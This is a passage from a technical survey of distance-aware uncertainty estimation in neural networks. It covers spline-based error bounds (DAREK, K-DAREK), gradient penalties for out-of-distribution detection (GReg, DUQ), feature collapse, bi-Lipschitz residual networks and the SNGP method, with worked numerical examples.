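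The bound is also harder to apply to classification than to regression, where the model predicts a quantity. A training example usually comes with a label rather than the true class probability, so $e$ is unknown. If the model is meant to predict the label itself, the true function jumps from 0 to 1 at the class boundary and has no finite $A$.

### Spline networks that report the bound

Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2025), in *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks*, developed DAREK, a method that reports such a bound with every prediction. It works on networks of splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection has a learned spline instead of the single weight used in an ordinary network. DAREK places the knots at selected training inputs, so the distance to a knot is also a distance to data. Training is otherwise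 unchanged, and the bound does not affect the predictions.

Splines permit a tighter bound than $e+(A+B)d$ if the user can also limit the higher derivatives of the true function. The simplest spline consists of straight lines. Between knots at $a$ and $b$ where the line matches the true function, its error is at most

$$\frac{M}{2}\,(x-a)(b-x)$$

if the second derivative of the true function never exceeds $M$ in size. The slope and the second derivative of the cosine never exceed 1. With knots at 0 and 2, the error at $x=1$ is therefore at most 0.5, while the general bound with $A=B=1$ gives 2. DAREK uses the corresponding formula for cubic splines. Because that formula can become very loose far from the knots, DAREK takes the smaller of the two bounds, then adds an allowance for the errors that the model makes at the knots themselves.

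For a network of several layers, the method multiplies the inner layer's error bound by the outer layer's Lipschitz constant and adds the outer layer's own error bound. With an inner bound of 0.1, a constant of 3 and an outer bound of 0.2, the total is 0.5. This step requires a Lipschitz constant for the true counterpart of each layer, which nobody can observe. DAREK assumes a constant for the whole function and divides it among the splines by a rule of thumb. In a test on the cosine that ignored errors at the knots, the true function fell outside the bounds at 17% of points when the constant was divided equally. Giving every spline the full constant reduced this to 5% but made the bounds much wider. With equal division and the errors at the knots included, the rate was 0.7%.

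Ataei and colleagues call an uncertainty estimate $u$ distance-aware if it rises with the distance $d(x)$ to the nearest training point or knot. For smooth functions, they write this as

$$\nabla u(x)^{\top}\,\nabla d(x)\ \ge 0\quad\text{for every input } x.$$

Sampled distance awareness (SDA) is the share of test inputs at which a small step directly away from the nearest knot does not lower the uncertainty. It uses a sample because checking every input is impossible. An uncertainty estimate that ignores distance scores around 50%.

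They measured SDA on a task where the model predicts a box around the face in a celebrity photograph from a short list of numbers summarising the picture. With the simpler of two kinds of summary, one-layer DAREK scored 68% for lists of 2 numbers, 97% for 20 and 95% for 100. Ensembles of spline networks scored between 43% and 57%. A Gaussian process, which compares each input with stored training points and becomes less certain as the similarity falls, scored 100%.

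A high SDA can mean very little. An estimate that is the same everywhere scores 100%, because no step lowers it. An approximate Gaussian process scored 100% in all four tests with 20 or 100 numbers, and its prediction error was also identical to three decimals in all four, as would happen if it predicted nearly the same box for every photograph.

A later version, K-DAREK, replaces the inner splines with small ReLU networks and applies spectral normalisation to them. In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) removed the normalisation in a test on the function $10\cos x$. Accuracy hardly changed, but the average error bound grew from 10 to 2,379. Without a low Lipschitz constant for the inner networks, the bound is still valid but far too wide to use.

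They also tested what happens when the assumed constant is too low. With the constant estimated from the data, 1.5% of test values fell outside the bound, which they attribute to noise. With half that constant the rate was 6.6%, and with a tenth it was 44.5%. The prediction error stayed at about 0.58 throughout, so one cannot tell from the model's accuracy that its bounds are wrong.

A bound can avoid such failures by being wide. When K-DAREK learned the cosine from 1,000 examples, no test value fell outside its bounds, but the average bound was 2.07 for a function that ranges from $-1$ to 1. K-DAREK's typical error was about 0.03. The Gaussian process's average bound was 0.02, and 36% of the test values fell outside its bounds.

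Wide bounds are more useful where data are missing. In another experiment, the true function had a bump 10 units high in the middle, and the training data contained no points from that part. K-DAREK did not predict the bump, but its bounds contained the true function everywhere in the gap for all five versions of the function. The bounds from two neural networks with approximate Gaussian processes as output heads missed the true function at 54% to 98% of the points there. The ordinary Gaussian process contained the function completely in four of the five versions, with bounds 12 to 16 times narrower than K-DAREK's.

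Ataei and colleagues also used the bounds to steer a simulated car among other cars whose behaviour was unknown. The controller treated every disturbance within the bound as possible and chose an action safe under all of them. With the lowest disturbance to acceleration, the collision rate was 1.8% with DAREK and 1.1% with K-DAREK, or about 8 and 5 collisions in 450 runs. The car with K-DAREK got stuck more often, however, so both cars reached their goal equally often.

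### Knots where there are no data

*Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, September 2026) reports a flaw in DAREK that affects any model with more than one input. DAREK's first layer handles each input coordinate separately, so its error bound depends on how close each coordinate is to a knot's coordinate, even if those knot coordinates belong to different knots.

Suppose the knots are at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,2)$. The first coordinate has knots at $-1$ and $1$, and the second at $0$ and $2$. The interpolation part of the bound is zero at all four combinations, including $(-1,2)$ and $(1,0)$, where there are no data. The researchers call these two points fictitious knots. With $m$ knots and $n$ coordinates there are $m^n$ combinations, but only $m$ are real knots. For 15 knots and 100 coordinates, the total is about $4\times10^{117}$. Near a fictitious knot, the reported uncertainty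 falls as the input moves away from the data.

An error bound of zero can also be wrong there. The functions $0$ and $x_1-x_2+1$ are both zero at the two real knots, but differ by 2 at $(-1,2)$. DAREK's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the values of the true function's separate parts are known at the knots, but the data give only their sum. The simple bound $e+(A+B)d$ avoids this problem because it uses the distance between whole inputs. For a model that returns 0 everywhere and a true function $x_1-x_2+1$, the bound at $(-1,2)$ is $\sqrt2\times2$, or about 2.8.

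The repair, which Ataei and colleagues call drainage, adds a term proportional to the distance from the nearest real knot. Inside a small box around that knot, the method reports the original bound. Everywhere else, it reports the larger of the original bound and the new term. The researchers prove that this restores distance awareness if the new term rises steeply enough. Their condition makes the new term at least as large as the original bound everywhere outside the boxes, so the reported uncertainty there depends only on distance.

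| SDA | 2 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DAREK, one layer | 84.30% | 96.27% |
| The same with drainage | 99.50% | 99.85% |
| DAREK, two layers | 87.25% | 95.67% |
| The same with drainage | 99.75% | 98.36% |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 99.55% |

The test with two inputs used a synthetic function, and the one with 100 used the celebrity photographs. The flaw lowers SDA by only a few points because test inputs rarely fall close to a fictitious knot, and the researchers acknowledge that an average over such inputs can understate the failure. The new term makes uncertainty rise with distance, but they acknowledge that it is not a bound on how wrong the model might be. They suggest replacing it with a Lipschitz bound anchored at the real knots, which would bring the method back towards $e+(A+B)d$. As in the earlier versions, the network's predictions do not change.

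### Spreading low confidence from outlier examples

A smooth network has a low slope, so its output changes little between nearby inputs, and if it has learned to be unsure at one point, it stays unsure close to that point. *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Sharifi, Entesari et al., 2024) uses this property to get more out of auxiliary outliers, which are images from outside the classifier's task used as examples of out-of-distribution inputs during training.

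Their method, GReg, builds on an existing one that scores inputs by energy,

$$S(x)=-\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k},$$

and treats an input as OOD if $S$ exceeds a threshold. The existing method trains the network to give familiar images a low energy and outliers a high one. GReg adds a penalty on the length of $\nabla S$, but only at images whose energy is already on the correct side of a target value. If the network still mistakes an outlier for a familiar image, a flat score would spread the mistake.

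The reasoning is the same as for the robustness radius. Suppose the threshold is $-10$ and an outlier has an energy of $-5$. If the local Lipschitz constant of $S$ is 2.5, the method still flags every input within a distance of 2 from the outlier. If the penalty halves the constant, the distance doubles to 4. In practice this distance is not guaranteed, because Sharifi and colleagues use the gradient at the training images alone as a proxy for the local constant. They also assume that familiar and OOD inputs are well separated. Where they are close together, the penalty can just as easily spread a familiar score to an OOD input. An input far from both the familiar images and the outliers gets no protection.

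Energy also differs from confidence, since adding 100 to every logit lowers the energy by 100 but leaves confidence unchanged. A user of GReg therefore has to look at the energy, just as a user of DAREK has to look at the bound. The penalty can also help methods that act on confidence itself. Adding it to Outlier Exposure, which trains the softmax to give low confidence on outliers, lowered FPR95 from 21.8% to 18.8% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

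For energy training, the results from 2024 were mixed:

| Familiar data and network | FPR95 without penalty | FPR95 with penalty | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 11.3% | 7.9% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 64.4% | 56.3% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 62.8% | 59.6% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, DenseNet | 45.2% | 47.3% | 0.89 | 0.90 |

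Adding the penalty to energy training did not reduce accuracy on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, a DenseNet was 94.0% accurate before any training on outliers, 91.8% after energy training alone and 92.1% after energy training with the penalty.

A second version, GReg+, also groups the outliers by their features and picks examples with low and high energy from every group, so training covers more kinds of outlier. It reduced FPR95 to 35.1% on the ImageNet task and 30.6% on CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-100 came from the choice of outliers, since the same selection without the gradient penalty reached 31.8%.

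## Keeping gradients away from zero: the two-sided penalty

A network can satisfy any slope limit while ignoring most of its input. In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed preventing this by penalising gradients that are too small as well as those that are too large. They combined the penalty with an output head that measures distance in feature space, and called the method deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ).

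### How features collapse

Training for accuracy encourages a feature extractor to separate the classes but not to preserve any other information. Discarding information can even improve accuracy, because examples of one class are easier to group once their differences are gone. This becomes a problem when an unfamiliar input differs from the training data only in ways that the extractor discards. Its features then match those of a familiar input, so any output head that works from the features gives the same output for both.

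van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, drew a picture of this. They trained a network to separate two clouds of points in the plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through its feature extractor. The extractor squashed the plane almost onto a single line. One grid point, which lay far from both clouds in the input, landed on top of one of the classes.

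The output head can make collapse worse. The network in that picture had a Gaussian process as its output head, and the training objective for such a head includes the log determinant of a matrix of similarities between training examples. For two examples with similarity $k$, ignoring noise, the determinant is $1-k^2$, which is 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.99. A smaller determinant lowers the objective, so training draws the features of different examples together. One network of this type classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its AUROC for distinguishing them from SVHN house numbers was 0.498, no better than chance. Another network, which used a different approximation to the Gaussian process, had an AUROC of 0.876.

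### DUQ step by step

DUQ replaces the softmax with a comparison between the input's features and one stored point per class, the class centroid.

1. The feature extractor turns an input $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$. For CIFAR-10 the list has 512 numbers.

2. For each class $c$, a learned matrix $W_c$ turns the features into $n$ numbers. Each class has its own matrix, so each can disregard different features.

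3. The network measures how far these numbers are from the centroid $e_c$ and converts the distance into a kernel score:

$$K_c(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c\,h(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right).$$

4. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and the height of that score is its certainty.

The score is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the length scale $\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.1$, the value van Amersfoort and colleagues used for images, a typical difference of 0.1 between the numbers and the centroid's gives a score of 0.61, a difference of 0.2 gives 0.14, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores need not sum to 1, so they can all be close to zero.

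The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$-\ln K_{\text{correct}}-\sum_{\text{other } c}\ln(1-K_c).$$

If the correct class scores 0.9 and the only other class scores 0.2, the loss is $0.11+0.22=0.33$. Gradient descent adjusts the extractor and the matrices, while each centroid is a slowly moving average of $W_c\,h(x)$ over the recent training examples of its class. Networks of this kind date from the 1990s, but researchers abandoned them because the centroids were unstable and the gradients shrank during training. The moving average and the new loss largely solved both problems. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, DUQ without a gradient penalty was 92.4% accurate, the same as a softmax network with the same extractor.

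So far nothing in the method determines the features of inputs unlike the training data. For that, van Amersfoort and colleagues add the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\Bigl\lVert\nabla_x\sum_c K_c(x)\Bigr\rVert^2-1\right)^2.$$

The two-sided penalty is zero if the gradient of the summed scores has length 1, and it equals $\lambda$ if the sum does not change with the input. The one-sided version, $\lambda\max(0,\lVert\nabla_x\sum_c K_c\rVert^2-1)$, is zero in both cases.

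The two-sided penalty conflicts with the classification loss at the training examples. The loss is lowest when the correct class has a score of 1, but the gradient is zero there because 1 is the maximum score. Training has to compromise on a score slightly below 1. For example, suppose a network has a single feature, $W_c=1$, $n=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, and only the correct class has a score above zero. At a score of 0.99, the score changes by 1.40 per unit of feature, so the gradient has length 1 if the feature changes by 0.71 per unit of input. If the feature did not change at all, the gradient would be zero and the penalty would be $\lambda$, so the penalty discourages complete collapse at the training examples.

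The amount of sensitivity the penalty encourages depends on the example's position. Where the score is 0.9, it is steeper, so a feature slope of 0.24 is enough. Halfway between two centroids, one class's score falls as fast as the other's rises, so the sum over classes is flat even if the feature responds strongly to the input.

### Two moons

The clearest evidence for penalising small gradients comes from a toy problem, the two half-moons that Ulmer and Cinà also used. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a small DUQ network on 1,000 points with no penalty, with a one-sided penalty and with a two-sided penalty.

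Without a penalty, the network was highly certain in regions that extended far beyond the moons, and the one-sided penalty did not improve this. With the two-sided penalty, the network was certain on the moons and uncertain elsewhere, including the gap between them. An ensemble of softmax networks was uncertain only along a diagonal line between the classes, because its members generalised in nearly the same way.

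The researchers compared the three versions only visually. They scaled the colours within each figure and gave no scores, so the figures show where each network was most certain but not how certain it was. The result also depended on a small length scale, although accuracy did not. They acknowledge that a Gaussian process applied directly to the two coordinates handles this problem just as well, so the experiment mattered mainly as a first step towards images, where distances between raw pixels are much less useful.

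### Results on images in 2020

On images, the penalty had a large effect in one test and a small one in the other. These are the AUROC values that van Amersfoort and colleagues reported in 2020:

| Familiar and OOD data | Softmax | DUQ, no penalty | DUQ, two-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.906 | 0.861 | 0.927 ($\lambda=0.5$) |
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.843 | 0.948 | 0.955 ($\lambda=0.05$) |

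On CIFAR-10, changing the output head alone made detection worse than with a softmax, but adding the penalty made it better than with a softmax. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the large variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class strongly pushes the network to collapse them onto the centroid. The penalty raised the detection score by 0.066, well above the standard deviations of 0.032 without it and 0.013 with it. An ensemble of five softmax networks still did slightly better, at 0.933.

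For a classifier trained on the clothing images of FashionMNIST and tested against digits, almost all the improvement over the softmax came from the output head. The penalty raised AUROC by 0.007, which is no larger than the standard deviation over five runs, and higher weights undid the gain. At a weight of 0.1, AUROC was back to the 0.948 it had without a penalty, and it was 0.932 at 0.5 and 0.934 at 1. Against letters from NotMNIST, the same classifier had a higher AUROC at every weight tried, including 0.5, than the 0.933 it had without a penalty.

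The penalty weights were chosen without using the out-of-distribution (OOD) set for the final score. The FashionMNIST weight was tuned on NotMNIST, and the CIFAR-10 weight was the one that best separated correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and lengthened a pass through the training data from 27 to 103 seconds. At test time, DUQ needs one pass through one network, which makes it about four times as fast as an ensemble of five.

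The image experiments did not include a network trained with a one-sided penalty. The increase from 0.861 to 0.927 therefore shows that the two-sided penalty as a whole helped, but not how much of the gain came from raising small gradients and how much from lowering large ones. Only the two moons plots separate these effects.

Batch normalisation also complicates the penalty, because during training it makes the output for one input depend on the others in the batch, whereas the penalty treats each input separately. Gulrajani and colleagues therefore removed it from their critics, but DUQ's image networks kept it. *Uncertainty Aware Proposal Segmentation for Unknown Object Detection* (2021) tested the combination on a toy problem, with an RBF network like DUQ's and OOD points spread evenly around two clusters. The penalty alone somewhat reduced the problem of OOD points with low uncertainty,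 but with batch normalisation the number of such points rose. Training on examples placed at the boundary of a cluster constrained the network much more strongly than the penalty did.

### Directions the penalty does not reach

van Amersfoort and colleagues call their own explanation of the penalty "speculative". A gradient has only one direction, and the penalty does nothing about changes at right angles to it. Consider the function

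$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1.$$

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ has gradient $(1,0)$ at every input, so the gradient's length is always 1 and the two-sided penalty is zero everywhere. Yet the function does not depend on $x_2$ at all, so it takes the same value at $(3,0)$ and $(3,1000)$.

The same failure can occur in DUQ. In the single-feature network above, let the feature be $0.71\,x_1$ and let every training example have a score of 0.99. The gradient has length 1 at these examples, so the penalty there is zero. If the second coordinate, $x_2$, of a training example changes from 0 to 1,000, the score stays at 0.99. Whether the score should change depends on what $x_2$ represents, but the penalty doesn't let the user control whether it does.

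In two dimensions, the gradient leaves only one direction at each point in which the output does not change, to first order. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ pixel values, so the gradient leaves 3,071 such directions. These directions vary from one image to the next, so the network may still end up sensitive to many kinds of change across images. The penalty does not require this, however, and van Amersfoort and colleagues write that more work is needed to explain why it seems to encourage sensitivity. Two moons is close to the easiest case for a penalty on a single number, so success there is weak evidence that the penalty will work on images.

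### A bounded score has to go flat

If inputs can be arbitrarily far apart, no differentiable score with a fixed range, such as a class probability or $K_c$, can meet the stronger condition that the length of its gradient stays above a fixed positive value at every input, not only at the training examples.

Suppose that $s(x)$ always lies between 0 and 1. Pick any starting point $x_0$ and any distance $r$, and consider

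$$\varphi(x)=s(x)+\frac{\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2}{r^2}.$$

The second term grows without limit as $x$ moves away, so $\varphi$ has a lowest point $\bar x$. Its value there is at most $\varphi(x_0)=s(x_0)\le1$, so $\bar x$ is no more than $r$ from $x_0$. The gradient of $\varphi$ is zero at its lowest point, which gives

$$\lVert\nabla s(\bar x)\rVert=\frac{2\lVert\bar x-x_0\rVert}{r^2}\le\frac{2}{r}.$$

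Therefore, within 100 units of any input there is a point where the gradient norm is at most 0.02, and within 10,000 units there is a point where it is at most 0.0002.

This is a simple case of a theorem by Ivar Ekeland. Ekeland (1974), in *On the Variational Principle*, proved that any differentiable function with a finite lower bound has points where its derivative is as small as one likes, even if the function never reaches a minimum. Ekeland (2014), in *On the variational principle*, gives a version for non-negative functions that improves the bound above from $2/r$ to $s(x_0)/r$. Botelho (2020), in *A generalization of the Ekeland variational principle*, gives a full proof. It builds a sequence of points along which the function decreases at each step by at least $\varepsilon$ times the distance moved. Because the function is bounded below, the total distance is finite, so the points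 converge to one where the slope is at most $\varepsilon$.

The score has to be differentiable for this to hold, because a zigzag line with slopes of 1 and $-1$ stays within a fixed range while its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the corners. A ReLU network also has corners, but it cannot zigzag forever, because any ray eventually stays in a single affine region, as in the proof by Hein and colleagues. The gradient of a kernel score therefore tends to zero along almost any ray.

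Far from the data, DUQ's kernel scores should be flat, because they should all be close to zero. A penalty that forced the gradient to have length 1 there would make the scores rise again. DUQ avoids this only because it computes the penalty at training inputs.

### A steep logit has to grow

A logit has no fixed range, so its gradient can stay above a positive constant everywhere. But then the logit must take arbitrarily high values. Let $f$ be the difference between the logits of two classes A and B, and suppose that its gradient varies continuously and is never shorter than $c$. Start at any input $x_0$ and follow the gradient uphill. Each unit of path raises $f$ by at least $c$, and a path of length $r$ ends no more than $r$ from its start. Somewhere within a distance $r$, therefore,

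$$f(x)\ \ge\ f(x_0)+c\,r.$$

In this ball, $f$ is highest on the surface, because it cannot peak where its gradient is nonzero. So at every distance from $x_0$, some input has a value of $f$ that exceeds $f(x_0)$ by at least $c$ times that distance. If $f(x_0)=0$ and $c=0.1$, confidence in A reaches 99.9% somewhere within 70 units of $x_0$. Following the gradient downhill gives the same result for B.

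A lower limit on the slope of the logit difference forces confidence to be high far from the training data, whereas an upper limit only permits it. Limiting the slope of each logit separately from below does not force high confidence. For example, if two logits both equal $x_1$, each has a gradient of length 1, but their difference is always zero, so confidence is 0.5 everywhere.

Both arguments require inputs that can vary over a large enough distance. When pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1, a score such as $s(x)=x_1$ can stay within its range and still have a gradient of length 1 at every possible image. The arguments matter more for inputs without a natural limit, such as sensor readings or amounts of money.

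The features are a more promising place for a lower limit, provided that the output head responds to distance. The feature extractor $h(x)=x$ preserves every distance exactly, but with a linear output head, confidence still approaches 1 far from the training data. With a kernel score, certainty falls to zero, and it falls sooner when the features are more sensitive. In the single-feature example with $\sigma=0.1$, an input that starts at the centroid loses half its score after moving 0.12 units if the feature has a slope of 1, and only after 11.8 units if the slope is 0.01.

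A network can be sensitive at every point and still give different inputs the same features. Suppose a network turns a single number $t$ into the features $(\cos t,\sin t)$. As $t$ increases, the features move around a circle at a constant speed of 1 and return to the same place every time $t$ grows by $2\pi$. A gradient measures only the effect of small steps, so ruling this out requires a condition that compares the distances between inputs with the distances between their features.

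### The dispute in generative networks

DUQ took the two-sided penalty from Wasserstein GANs, where the early evidence for it was weak. Gulrajani and colleagues compared the two forms on randomly chosen architectures. The two-sided penalty gave the better image score in 100 trials and the one-sided penalty in 77, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, found two gaps in the argument that an optimal critic already has gradients of length 1. The result applies to lines between pairs matched by the way of turning the generated data into the real data that requires the least total movement, but training pairs examples at random. The result also assumes that the optimal critic is differentiable. If the real data follow a bell curve around 0 and the generated data are an even mixture of two such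 curves around $-1$ and 1, an optimal critic is $-|x|$, which has a sharp peak at 0, where real data are most common. A smooth network that approximates this peak must have a slope of zero at the top, which the two-sided penalty penalizes.

They also tested both forms. On CIFAR-10, the one-sided penalty gave a higher Inception score, a measure of how recognisable and varied the generated images are, at all five penalty weights they tried. At a weight of 10, the one-sided penalty scored 7.99 and the two-sided penalty 7.84. At 200, they scored 7.72 and 7.47. At a weight of 5, where the two-sided penalty worked well, gradients below 1 contributed almost nothing to it, so in practice it was nearly one-sided.

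Other comparisons of the two-sided and one-sided penalties were closer. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) searched for the input change that alters the critic's output most and penalised the slope along it. The two forms performed similarly at a penalty weight of 10, but the two-sided form was less stable at other weights. In *Gradient Penalty from a Maximum Margin Perspective*, Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas (2019) argue that the theory sets only an upper limit on the gradient, so a penalty should act only on gradients above it. With the usual Euclidean gradient length, however, their CIFAR-10 results were nearly tied. For a Wasserstein GAN, the Fréchet distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, was 37.6 with the two-sided penalty and 37.8 with the one-sided. For another type of GAN, it was 32.8 and 33.9. The one-sided form was clearly better only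 in some settings that measured gradient length differently. They trained each network once, so small differences are weak evidence.

*$(f,\Gamma)$-Divergences* (2020) raises a more general objection, which applies to a wider family of ways to compare two distributions. A penalty that replaces a strict constraint should be zero at the exact solution of the constrained problem. The two-sided penalty can meet this standard for the Wasserstein distance, but generally not for the rest of the family, because the optimal critic's gradient need not have length 1 in those cases.

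DUQ would fail the same test, since a network with a perfect score of 1 at every training example has zero gradients there and incurs the full penalty. But van Amersfoort and colleagues added the penalty to move the network away from the solution that the classification loss favours, not to approximate a known solution. The objective of a Wasserstein GAN also makes the critic steep by itself, so a lower limit on the slope adds little. Petzka and colleagues prove that an optimal critic always uses the full slope it is allowed. The loss in DUQ, by contrast, rewards features that ignore differences within a class. The results from GANs, including Gulrajani and colleagues' success with a two-sided penalty, are therefore weak evidence for or against using one in a classifier.

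### Residual blocks

In a residual network, each block computes $x+g(x)$, where $g$ is the part that learns. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that a penalty forcing the block's gradient to have length 1 can push $g$ towards zero, so that the block returns its input unchanged.

With a single variable, the block's slope is $1+g'(x)$. Its absolute value is 1 only if $g'(x)$ is 0 or $-2$, so a smooth block that meets this condition everywhere can only shift its input or flip and shift it. With more variables, a smooth block that neither stretches nor shrinks any direction can rotate, reflect or shift its input but cannot bend it. A stack of such blocks has the same limitation, so it cannot straighten a curved boundary between classes.

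This is a serious problem for a penalty on each block, and a reason not to simply move DUQ's penalty from the final score to the individual blocks. Because DUQ penalizes only that one number at the end of the network, one block can triple a distance and a later one can reduce it to a third, and both can bend the data. DUQ's CIFAR-10 model was a residual network with 93.2% accuracy, which would be impossible if its blocks had all become identity maps.

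### Other targets and invertible networks

van Amersfoort and colleagues recognised that the sum of the scores was not an obvious target. In principle, sensitivity of the features $h(x)$ should be enough, and they also considered the separate kernel scores. Both are lists of numbers, so to avoid computing a full Jacobian, they estimated its size from gradients of random combinations of the outputs. Both targets gave good uncertainty on the two moons, but not consistently. Using the same random combination for a whole batch reduced the noise and worked well on the moons, but the results on larger data sets were unsatisfactory. They kept the summed scores because the gradient of a single number is exact and cheap, even though its theoretical justification is weaker.

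Even with a perfect estimate of the Jacobian, the penalty could not have made the features respond to every change in the input. The CIFAR-10 extractor turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features, so at any image at least 2,560 independent directions leave the features unchanged for very small steps. A penalty on the overall size of the Jacobian would not even ensure a response in the other 512, because a large response in one direction can make up for no response in the rest.

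They also tried a feature extractor made of invertible layers, which never gives two different inputs identical features. Combined with the kernel scores, this gave strong results on the two moons without a gradient penalty. An invertible network cannot reduce the number of dimensions between layers, so on images it needs a great deal of memory, and they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty from it. They concluded that reducing the number of dimensions is an important part of why image classifiers work. Invertibility also doesn't guarantee that distant inputs stay far apart. The map from $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_1,\,0.001\,x_2)$ is invertible, but inputs that are 100 units apart along the second axis end up only 0.1 apart.

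By 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues had dropped the two-sided penalty. They described it as a soft constraint that is slow to compute, hard to optimise and sensitive to its weight in the loss. They replaced it with spectral normalisation in a network with residual connections. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) later attributed most of the reduction in feature collapse to the residual connections.

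## Preserving distances through the architecture

A gradient penalty on a single score controls the network's response in only one direction at each input. A stricter requirement is that the feature extractor keep any two different inputs apart by an amount proportional to the distance between them. Researchers who impose this requirement rely on the design of the layers rather than an extra term in the loss.

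### A lower bound on every distance

A feature extractor $h$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are fixed numbers $0<L_1\le L_2$ such that

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\ \le\ \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\ \le\ L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. The right-hand inequality is the ordinary Lipschitz condition. The left-hand inequality excludes $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ and the map to $(\cos t,\sin t)$, which both have gradients of length 1 everywhere and still give distant inputs the same output.

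In 2020, Liu and colleagues proposed combining a distance-preserving feature extractor with an output head whose uncertainty depends on distances between features. Suppose the head measures the similarity of two inputs as $e^{-\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2/2}$, and the lower bound is $L_1=0.5$. An input 6 units from every training input then has features at least 3 units from theirs, so its similarity to each training input is at most about 0.011. If $L_1=0.001$, the input has to be 3,000 units away before the condition guarantees the same, so a positive lower bound is not enough if it is tiny.

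### Why residual blocks keep inputs apart

If the learned part $g$ of a residual block $x+g(x)$ always changes by less than $x$ does, the block maps different inputs to different outputs.

Suppose $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $a$, with $a<1$. The difference between the block's outputs for $x$ and $x'$ is

$$(x-x')+\bigl(g(x)-g(x')\bigr).$$

The second term is at most $a\lVert x-x'\rVert$ long. By the triangle inequality, the sum is therefore at most $(1+a)\lVert x-x'\rVert$ and at least $(1-a)\lVert x-x'\rVert$ long. The next block applies the same factors to the distance it receives, so for a stack of $n$ blocks

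$$(1-a)^n\lVert x-x'\rVert\ \le\ \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\ \le\ (1+a)^n\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

With $a=0.5$ and $n=10$, the factors are about 0.001 and 58. Two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, are at most 55.4 units apart. For the two most different images, the lower bound guarantees only that their features are at least 0.054 apart, a distance to which the head above would give a similarity of 0.9985. Making the head more sensitive to small distances does not solve this, because the upper bound allows the network to stretch the distance between two similar images by a factor of up to 58.

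The bounds cannot be improved without further assumptions. If $g(x)=-0.5x$ in every block, ten blocks shrink every distance by a factor of 1,024, and if $g(x)=0.5x$, they stretch every distance by a factor of 58. Lowering $a$ tightens the bounds but keeps each block closer to the identity. With $a=0.1$, ten blocks multiply distances by between 0.35 and 2.6. For any $a$ below 1, a stack of blocks acting on a single variable is an increasing function, so it cannot represent $-x$.

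### SNGP step by step

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gives the full version of Liu and colleagues' method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large data sets because doubling the number of examples multiplies the computation by eight. SNGP uses an approximation that fits into ordinary training. For two classes, it works as follows.

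1. At every training step, the program estimates the largest singular value of each weight matrix in the residual blocks. If the value exceeds a chosen bound $c$, the program scales the matrix down to $c$. Otherwise it leaves the matrix alone.

2. The output head turns the features $h(x)$ into $D$ random features,
$$\phi(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos\bigl(W h(x)+b\bigr).$$
The program draws the entries of $W$ from a standard normal distribution and those of $b$ evenly between 0 and $2\pi$, and never trains them. The product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ then approximates the similarity $e^{-\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2/2}$, more closely as $D$ grows.

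3. The logit difference is a weighted sum of the random features, $m(x)=\phi(x)^\top\beta$. Training adjusts $\beta$ together with the feature extractor, using the usual classification loss and a penalty on large weights.

4. During the last pass through the training data, the program adds up the matrix
$$\Sigma^{-1}=I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top,$$
where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for example $i$. Its inverse $\Sigma$ describes how uncertain the weights $\beta$ remain.

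5. For a new input, the variance of the logit difference is $v(x)=\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)$, and the model reports the probability
$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1+\pi v(x)/8}}\right).$$

To see how confidence falls, suppose that 750 training examples of class A all have the same features and that the examples of class B are far away. With the exact similarity instead of its random approximation, training settles at a logit difference of 5 for these examples. At other points in feature space, the model gives:

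| Distance in features | Similarity | Logit difference | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.00 | 0.17 | 0.992 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 3.03 | 0.69 | 0.936 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.512 |

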